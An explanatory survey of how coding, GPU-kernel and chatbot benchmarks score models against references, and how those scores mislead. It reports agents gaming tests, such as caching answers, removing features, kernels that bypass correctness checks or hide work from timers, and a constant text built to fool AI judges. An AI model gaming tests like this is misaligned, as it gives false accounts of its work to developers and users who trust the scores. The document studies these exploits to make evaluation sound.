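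A high threshold makes some crude tricks less useful. Shetty and Jain (2025) used GPT-5 to judge whether agents' patches were genuine improvements by comparing them with the experts'. In about 30% of attempts, the agent tried to game the task, for example by storing answers for reuse or removing features. In about 18% of all attempts, it did this and still passed the correctness tests. That share fell as the speed requirement rose, because many of the tricks didn't speed up the code enough. GSO's leaderboard now also gives a score that penalizes detected tricks.

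SWE-fficiency rejects patches that detect when they are being timed, and it starts a new process for every timed run so that stored results don't carry over. But a narrow optimization can still score higher than the expert's patch. In a task about rotating shapes in the plotting library Matplotlib, the expert simplified the arithmetic and made the script 1.9 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored the last rotation for reuse and made the script 2.4 times as fast, about 1.3 times the expert's speedup. The stored rotation helps only when the same angle comes up twice in a row.

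### Testing the reference itself

Scoring against an expert also assumes that the expert's patch makes the code faster on other machines. Chen and colleagues tested this for GSO, SWE-fficiency and *SWE-Perf* (2025), a similar benchmark with 140 tasks. They ran every expert patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors of different ages. A patch stayed valid only if it met its benchmark's entry requirements in all 12 runs.

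| | Tasks | Faster than the original in all runs | Valid in all runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

GSO's 39 looks worse than it is, because most of the patches that failed still made the code faster in every run. GSO's entry rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test, so one weak result in 12 runs disqualifies a task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement may exclude usable tasks.

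Timings varied less on SWE-Perf than on the other two benchmarks, but it has a more basic problem, which is that the typical expert patch hardly changed the running time. SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which check correctness and may barely exercise the code that the expert improved. With so small an expert gain, an agent that did nothing would match the expert under either GSO's or SWE-fficiency's rule. *SWE-Perf* concludes that models fall well short of expert-level optimization, but this needs confirmation on tasks where the experts' gains are larger.

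Shetty and colleagues had reported that GSO's scores stay the same across three machine configurations, even though raw speedups vary. The audit reran only the experts' patches, not the agents', so it doesn't refute this. An agent's speedup could rise or fall with the expert's and leave the ratio unchanged.

### Recent scores

On GSO, the best score rose from under 5% in May 2025 to at least 41.2% by the end of April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led the eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared. Because GSO counts a task as solved only if the agent's patch achieves at least 95% of the expert patch's speedup, this rise means that agents now match experts on far more of the tasks.

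Progress on SWE-fficiency is harder to interpret. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from 2026, at 0.348. The page gives 1 as the maximum score, but 1 is the expert's level, and a better agent could exceed it. MiniMax M3's score is 55% higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.225, but Opus 4.5 would have come within 0.01 of MiniMax M3 if it had matched the expert on one more task.

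## GPU kernels: average speedups over a chosen baseline

Language models also write GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. The reference is usually existing library code rather than an expert's patch, and papers often summarize the results as an average speedup over it. A high average may mean that the kernels are good, but it can also come from running the library code in a slow mode or from a few wrong timings.

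*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that much of this work uses. Its 250 tasks are 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete AI models (Level 3). For each task, the language model receives working code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark compares the outputs of the two versions on five random inputs, then times both to find the speedup over PyTorch.

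To rank language models, Ouyang and colleagues count the tasks on which the replacement is both correct and fast enough:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, and fast₁ is the share with a correct kernel that also beats PyTorch. As with GSO's threshold, any speedup above p counts the same. The score also depends heavily on the number of attempts. On Level 2, DeepSeek-V3's fast₁ rose from 4% with one attempt per task to 37% with the best of 100.

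### One kernel, several speedups

PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, which is called eager mode. Its compiler, torch.compile, can merge several operations into one kernel. Ouyang and colleagues compared the generated kernels with both versions. Each cell below shows fast₁ against eager PyTorch, then against compiled PyTorch.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 2% / 2% |
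| OpenAI o1 | 10% / 28% | 24% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% / 29% | 7% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% / 18% | 5% / 4% | 0% / 4% |

On Level 1, DeepSeek-R1's kernels are faster than compiled PyTorch three times as often as they are faster than eager PyTorch, even though compiled PyTorch should be the faster baseline. Compiled code has some extra overhead on every run, and many Level 1 tasks were so short that this overhead made it slower than eager code.

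The choice of baseline also changes the order of the models. On Level 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 7% to GPT-4o's 5% against eager PyTorch, but 2% to GPT-4o's 4% against compiled PyTorch. On Level 3, GPT-4o goes from a tie for last to a tie for first, though this depends on only two of the 50 tasks.

Even within eager mode, one setting can determine whether a kernel counts as faster. Recent Nvidia GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices quickly. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, PyTorch uses them fully only if the user turns on a setting called TF32, which slightly reduces precision and can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. KernelBench left TF32 off, so a generated kernel could call Nvidia's matrix library with Tensor Cores switched on and appear much faster than PyTorch, even though PyTorch calls the same library.

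*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) timed PyTorch again with the setting on. PyTorch ran more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. On Level 2, this reduced the geometric mean speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels from 1.67 to 0.88, although the kernels hadn't changed.

Both figures can come from accurate timings, but they use different baselines. The 0.88 figure is more useful for a programmer who can get most of the benefit by changing one line. It doesn't rule out GPT-5.5 beating well-configured PyTorch, since GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on Level 2 with a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default.

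Changing the baseline doesn't affect how models rank by geometric mean speedup if they all solve the same tasks, but it can determine whether a paper's claim to beat PyTorch is true.

The PyTorch code in a task can also be wasteful. One KernelBench task multiplies each row of a table by its own number. The reference code puts those numbers on the diagonal of a huge matrix of zeros, then performs a full matrix multiplication. A system called CUDA-L1 multiplied the rows directly and was 64 times as fast. That speedup is real, but it mostly reflects the reference's inefficiency.

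### One false result in 250

Suppose 250 kernels are each 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch, but a timing error makes one of them appear 450 times as fast.

| Summary | Correct timings | One false result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| fast₁ | 100% | 100% |

If 249 kernels have a speedup of 1.1 and one has a false speedup of 450, the arithmetic mean is 2.90, and the false result accounts for 62% of the sum. The geometric mean rises by only 2.4%, because taking the 250th root shrinks the effect of any one result. It would take about 40 such errors to raise the geometric mean to 2.9. The median would stay at 1.1 even with 124 of them.

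The 450 is a measurement error, but the averaging would be flawed even if the kernel really were 450 times as fast, because it gives that one result 62% of the total. A user who spends equal time on all 250 tasks would then finish the whole set about 1.10 times as fast, which is the harmonic mean of the speedups.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and improve kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over both eager and compiled PyTorch.

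Outsiders soon found problems. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. Another user found that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check.

Sakana confirmed this in a statement reproduced in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its system had exploited the way the test code handled memory, so some kernels were never checked for correctness. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, describes an exploit that fits this account. The kernel does nothing, and the checker reads memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer.

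Sakana apologized, strengthened its tests and promised to revise its claims, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the improvement was "closer to the 10% to 100% level" in preliminary results, as quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

This was a measurement fault. The claim concerned the highest speedups rather than an average, so a better averaging rule wouldn't have corrected it.

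The project's web page now presents a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). It gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x, and introduces a stricter test system.

Sakana had also published about 30,000 kernels, which other researchers still use for comparison. For each of 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) sensibly used the fastest kernel marked correct that neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch. But it compared Sakana's published speedups over an older version of PyTorch with its own speedups over a newer one, so the baselines still differed.

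### CUDA-L1

CUDA-L1 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, with the measured speedup as its reward. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) first reported in *CUDA-L1* an average speedup of 17.7x on KernelBench and a maximum of 449x. They later lowered these figures to 3.12x and 120x. One version of the paper has the new figures in its abstract and the old ones in its results tables.

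They trained the system on an Nvidia A100 and tested its kernels on other GPUs as well:

| GPU | Mean, early | Mean, revised | Median, early | Median, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7 | 3.12 | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.12 | 1.65 | 1.31 |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.50 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 | 1.71 | 1.32 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.37 | 1.54 | 1.34 |

On the A100, the revision cut the mean by 82% but the median by only 22%. The early median already indicated that the mean didn't describe a typical kernel. About 68% of the kernels had speedups between 1 and 2.72. On the H100, one kernel with a speedup of 1,001 contributed 4 to the average speedup of 17.8. Of all the GPUs tested, the RTX 3090 had the highest early mean and the lowest early median.

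Two systems in the early results also rank differently by mean than by median. A partly trained version of CUDA-L1 had a higher mean speedup than DeepSeek-V3 with an evolutionary search (4.12 against 3.31), but a lower median (1.10 against 1.18).

Much of the inflation probably came from one timing flaw. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue, so work that a kernel put in another queue was not counted. The *CUDA-L1* project page reports that 82 of the 250 kernels in the initial implementation did this, giving an overall speedup of 18 that was "entirely fake". The early paper reported a similar figure, 17.7. Li and colleagues fixed the flaw by making the timer wait for every queue.

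So many false results would also have distorted the geometric mean. If 82 of 250 kernels each appear 10 times as fast as they are, the geometric mean rises by a factor of 10^(82/250), or 2.1. The median would be more robust, but if all 82 false results ranked above the 168 valid ones, only about a quarter of the valid kernels would reach the median speedup.

Repeating the measurements would not have exposed the flaw. Li and colleagues tested any speedup above 3x on a second GPU of the same type and accepted it if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches random errors, but if the timer leaves out the same work on every run, both results will be wrong and still agree.

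Outside testers raised further objections on the *CUDA-L1* page at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Some kernels returned results saved from earlier runs. Others gained speed by turning on PyTorch features that were off in the baseline. One tester tried five tasks at random and found speedups below 1.5 once these problems were fixed. Five tasks are too few to estimate an average for all 250, but the complaint about baselines doesn't depend on the sample. Li and colleagues replied that they had fixed the timing and added comparisons with compiled PyTorch and with CUDA graphs, a standard way to reduce the time spent launching kernels.

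### Checking that the work was done

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, recommends comparing every result with the physical limits of the hardware. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the computation. A kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds therefore can't have done the full multiplication.

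This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to predict the trick. However, it catches only physically impossible results. If PyTorch takes ten times the minimum possible time on a task, a false ninefold speedup will pass.

The update also made many tasks larger. Dozens had finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide differences in speed. The task for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. The developers also repaired tasks whose correct output varied so little that a kernel could pass by returning a constant. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 tasks for problems such as this.

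*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores kernels against the hardware limit, which engineers call the "speed of light" (SOL), instead of a software baseline. This removes the incentive to pick slow PyTorch code as a baseline, and the reference doesn't change when PyTorch improves. The score still depends on accurate timing. In one case, a kernel did its calculation during setup and nothing during the timed repeats. The benchmark therefore randomizes the inputs for its correctness tests and clears the GPU's cache before each timed run.

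*CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, includes such defences in its rules. It gives a submission credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker defence. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs showed speedups above 1,000x because kernels saved their first answer and returned it again. The researchers then added rules against this to every agent's prompt. CUDA-L1 found that instructions alone were not enough to stop the timing exploit.

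In tests by Zhang and colleagues, KernelBench's standard inputs contained no negative numbers, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input untouched whenever the input had the same shape as the test's, and got a 374-fold speedup. The team also tested kernels on hidden inputs, including the standard inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and counted a kernel as incorrect if it failed on any of them.

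Using both the hidden tests and the faster baseline lowered GPT-5.5's overall geometric mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. The models had five independent attempts at each task but couldn't revise a kernel after seeing errors or timings, so an agent that can might score higher.

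Few exploits seem to have survived. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six as suspect, four of which proved to be hacks. But the hidden tests always use the same four transformations, so a developer who knows these could train a model to pass the tests.

### What a wrong kernel should count

Even with better timing, evaluators must decide how to count the tasks that a model fails. Li and colleagues give a failed kernel a speedup of 0, which would make a geometric mean 0. Zhang and colleagues instead leave failures out of their geometric mean, which can reward a model for failing. A model whose two correct kernels have speedups of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a geometric mean of 0.3, but it would get 0.9 if the slower kernel were wrong.

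Leaving out failures also means that models' averages can cover different tasks, so the baseline no longer cancels exactly. Four of the seven models show how the ranking depends on the measure:

| Model | Correct | Geometric mean, correct kernels only | fast₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 (1st) | 53.0% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61 (3rd) | 39.7% (7th) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 (4th) | 42.1% (4th) |
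| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48 (6th) | 42.9% (3rd) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is third by the geometric mean and last by fast₁, which counts failures against the model. Gemini 3 Flash solves more tasks than Sonnet and beats PyTorch more often, but many of its kernels that don't beat PyTorch must be very slow. The two models differ in fast₁ by only about eight tasks.

A programmer who tests each kernel can keep PyTorch's version whenever the new one is wrong or slower. Counting wrong and slower kernels as a speedup of 1 would therefore measure what that programmer gains. It would also stop a model from improving its score by breaking a slow kernel. But the score would not show how slow the rejected kernels were, and a false speedup that passed every check would still get full credit.

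## AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard: win rates against one fixed model

Researchers can't measure the quality of an essay or a piece of advice as directly as they can time a GPU kernel, so AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two chatbot benchmarks, use a language model as a judge. For each prompt, the judge compares the tested model's answer with that of one fixed reference model. The tested model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which it wins.

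AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its reference and judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). For each prompt, the judge sees the evaluated model's answer and the reference's answer in random order and gives the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the reference scores 50% against itself. Arena-Hard has harder prompts from real users, and its judge picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss.

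Testing a new model is cheap and takes only one set of comparisons, all against the same reference model. When LMSYS (2024) launched Arena-Hard, it put the cost at $25 per model, compared with $10 for AlpacaEval. However, the ranking can depend on which reference model is used.

### A cycle with a faultless judge

Suppose users send three equally common types of prompt, and the quality of each model's answers is fixed.

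| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a benchmark has equal numbers of three types of prompt, model A can beat model R on types 1 and 2, R can beat model B on types 2 and 3, and B can beat A on types 1 and 3. Each winner is then preferred on two thirds of the prompts, so the top-ranked model changes with the reference.

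| Reference | R's win rate | A's win rate | B's win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 67% | 33% | A |
| A | 33% | 50% | 67% | B |
| B | 67% | 33% | 50% | R |

The cycle arises even though the judge picks the better answer every time, because the models are good at different things and a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

The ranking also depends on the reference's quality. Suppose a reference gives equally good answers to all three types. If their quality is 0.5, B leads A by 100% to 67%. If it is 2, A leads by 67% to 33%, and if it is 3.5, B leads again, by 33% to 0%. Against such a reference, the win rate is the share of prompts on which a model clears a fixed bar set by the reference's quality, much like GSO's threshold for coding agents.

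A developer can exploit this. With R as the reference, B gets no extra credit for scoring 4 instead of 2.1 on type 1. If B's developer traded some of that quality for better answers on type 2, so that B scored 2.1, 2.1 and 1, its win rate would double to 67% while its average quality fell from 2 to 1.73. AlpacaEval reduces the problem by using the judge's probabilities, which may be higher for larger wins, but no prompt can count for more than one full win.

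### Real judges

Real judges also make non-transitive judgements, such as preferring X to Y and Y to Z but Z to X. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, using each in turn as the reference. For four sets of three models, they found non-transitive judgements on 4 to 8% of prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and on 21 to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

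Most of these cases involved near-ties. Xu and colleagues counted a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and two ties and a win among three answers as a violation. A sensible judge that detects only large differences could produce that pattern. Without the rule for ties, violations fell to less than 3% of prompts for both judges.

GPT-4 Turbo's preferences also depended on the order of the answers. When it compared Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet, two models of similar strength, it preferred the same model in both orders on only 59% of the prompts. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced its non-transitive judgements by 17 to 44%. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its preferences depend less on order, but raised the number of non-transitive cases among three similar models from 68 to 153 out of 805.

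Much of this averages out over 805 prompts. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. When it judged each pair only once, in random order, there was at least one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

The reference still affected the rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 references, and on average 61% kept the same rank between any two. This is a strict test, because swapping two adjacent models changes both their ranks. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the judge's non-transitive preferences, but the example of R, A and B shows that models with uneven strengths can cause it even with a perfect judge, so a better judge might not remove it.

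### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues recommend dropping the fixed reference and comparing every model with every other. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The fit chooses the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. In the example above, R, A and B each win one comparison and lose one by the same margin, so they get equal strengths. This is reasonable, since all three have the same average quality.

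To see whether this helps in practice, Xu and colleagues compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Their 20 models form 190 pairs. The rank correlations they report imply the following numbers of pairs in a different order from the human ranking. (Length control is a correction for long answers, described below.)

| | One fixed reference | All pairs |
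|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 35 | 30 |
| With length control | 17 | 13 |

Comparing every model with every other corrects the order of four or five pairs, while controlling for answer length corrects 17 or 18. The judge's bias toward long answers was therefore a larger problem than the use of one fixed baseline.

The method also takes 190 matches of 805 prompts each to rank 20 models, instead of the 19 needed against one fixed model. Xu and colleagues propose a shorter tournament, in which a new model first meets a random opponent and then repeatedly meets the model closest to its estimated strength. A model joining a leaderboard of 128 would need about 7 matches instead of one against every model, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost exactly as well as the full tournament's. The remaining drawback is that the estimated strengths depend on which models take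 part, as human-vote ratings do.

### The strongest model makes the worst reference

Many leaderboards will keep a fixed reference to save money, so it matters which model they choose. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as references on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The paper then checked how closely the ranking from each reference matched the same judge's ranking from all pairs.

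They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that the two rankings order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows the range of results using five of the 22 references, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the share of informative prompts, meaning those on which two models get different verdicts against the reference, averaged over all pairs of models.

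| Reference | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Pairs in a different order | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 10 | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 45.5% |

(A summary table in the paper gives 0.983 and 0.844 as the best and worst values, but the gap is the same.)

The strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o3, was the worst reference under all five judges. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts, the other models' results differed only in whether they lost slightly or clearly.

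A middling reference works better because it distinguishes between more pairs of models. Suppose a share p of the models beat the reference on some prompt and the rest lose. Two models picked at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is one half but only 18% when p is one tenth. So if the judge gives only wins and losses, even an ideal reference leaves the average pair of models tied on about half of the prompts. Arena-Hard has five possible verdicts, which allows the somewhat higher shares of differing verdicts in the table.

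By the same logic, a very weak reference should be as bad as a very strong one, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, was a poor reference with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with two of the other judges. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the old and weak Falcon 40B was the worst reference, with an agreement of 0.600, and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was second worst, at 0.782. AlpacaEval's own reference is also a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the gain that Xu and colleagues got from comparing all pairs.

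Agreement with the all-pairs ranking shows only how well a reference matches one judge's full set of comparisons. Agreement with human votes was much lower. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the reference to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B. The all-pairs ranking reached 0.495, barely above the 0.480 average for single references. Comparing every pair measures the judge's preferences more accurately, but those preferences may differ from people's.

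Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst references differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in agreement with human votes, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. The comparison is a little unfair because the best and worst of 22 references tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Even so, benchmark builders usually spend far more effort on the judge.

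### Too few prompts for close rivals

Uninformative prompts also make the benchmark smaller than it looks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a leaderboard needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Stronger model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best reference | Total with o3 |
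|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough to detect a 60–40 split but not a 55–45 one, whichever reference model it uses. Even a statistical test that accounts for the size of each win would need about 930 prompts to detect a 55–45 split. Leaderboards shouldn't treat models this close as clearly ranked.

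Adding prompts doesn't make up for a bad reference model. By about 600 prompts, rankings based on the average reference agreed with human votes about as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but rankings based on o3 still agreed much less.

To rank two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair. Three models form three pairs, so this takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside reference. For a full leaderboard, they recommend avoiding the strongest and weakest models as references and first testing a few candidate references on a small sample. In their trials, 10 prompts were enough to identify the least informative references.

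### Longer answers win more often

The methods so far assume that developers aren't trying to please the judge. Dubois and colleagues showed how easily developers could do so by telling six models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, then measuring their win rates. Three of the six show the effect.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw win rate** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
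| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| **Length-controlled win rate** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference) | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The reference model could score from 22.9% to 64.3% against its own standard answers, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were nearly tied, but either would have led by more than 7 points if its developer alone had prompted it for more detail.

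Some of this change may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But people who train a model against this score will learn that longer answers score higher, whether or not they help users. The March 2024 leaderboard was consistent with this. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, and its answers were nearly twice as long.

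### The length correction

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference's. They fitted a formula to the judge's preferences for each model:

P(model wins) = logistic(strength gap + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + difficulty term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The strength gap is the model's overall advantage over the reference. The length gap is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. The difficulty term adjusts for prompts on which the reference is unusually strong or weak.

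Length-Controlled AlpacaEval calculates the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all prompts. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, but its answers are longer by one standard deviation and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of about 65%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

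The correction narrowed the reference model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also lowered the Snorkel model to 30.0% and raised Claude 3 Opus to 40.4%, so Opus moved ahead of it. But the correction worked less well for other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scored 12 points higher with detailed instructions than with concise ones, compared with 14 before the correction. Claude 2.1's developer could still close a 5-point gap to the standard answers of that version of GPT-4 by asking Claude for detail.

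Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Other teams found lower correlations for the same corrected score. Xu and colleagues got 0.95 for their 20 models, and LMSYS got 0.91 for 20 top models when it presented Arena-Hard as a better alternative. The correlation depends heavily on which models are included, because models that differ widely in ability are easier to rank.

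### Objections to the correction

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model always writes more than the reference, there is no data on how good its shorter answers would be, and the formula has to extrapolate. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. They suspect that this problem inflated one of their own results, in which a model's length-controlled win rate rose by 7 points while its answers grew by about 1,900 characters. They didn't test this, but their statistical point is sound.

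A second objection, made in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), is that many prompts have no right length. A request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages. The study moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length.

The study instead puts a word limit in each prompt and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. This removes the reward for padding, but the score then partly measures how well a model follows length instructions. On the ordinary benchmark, GPT-4o had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%, compared with 34.4% for Llama 3 70B. With word limits, Llama's win rate was higher, at 38.5% to GPT-4o's 35.7%, because GPT-4o exceeded the limit on 39% of prompts and Llama on 10%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% and Llama about 43%.

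The correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the formula attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that makes the formula attribute less to length, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

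### A constant answer near the top

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) present striking evidence against these benchmarks in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They tested a program that answers every prompt with the same useless text, designed to mislead the judge.

| | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
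| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |

Length control made the result worse. The text was short, so the correction raised its win rate by almost 10 points.

Zheng and colleagues designed the text without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have stopped them. A better reference or a different averaging rule would not have stopped them either, because the failure was in the judge. A simple check for identical answers would catch this program, but the researchers warn that a cheater could use a language model to write less obvious versions.

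A high win rate is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also read the answers, though this doesn't mean that the leading models on either leaderboard cheated. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from a software company, an entry of this kind ranks first in AlpacaEval's leaderboard data.

### Judges that are related to the models

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference, and the first version of Arena-Hard also used GPT-4 models for both. This could distort the scores if judges favour answers like their own. An older copy of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 and Claude may also favour models trained on their outputs.

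Dubois and colleagues tested for such favouritism on a small scale by changing the judge while keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. The figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

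As a judge, Claude 3 Opus scored itself 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and scored the other three models an average of 5.6 points lower. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and the others an average of 6.9 points higher. So each judge raised its own score by 6 to 9 points relative to the other models. Part of this difference could instead come from GPT-4 Turbo favouring OpenAI's models, which are two of the four in the table.

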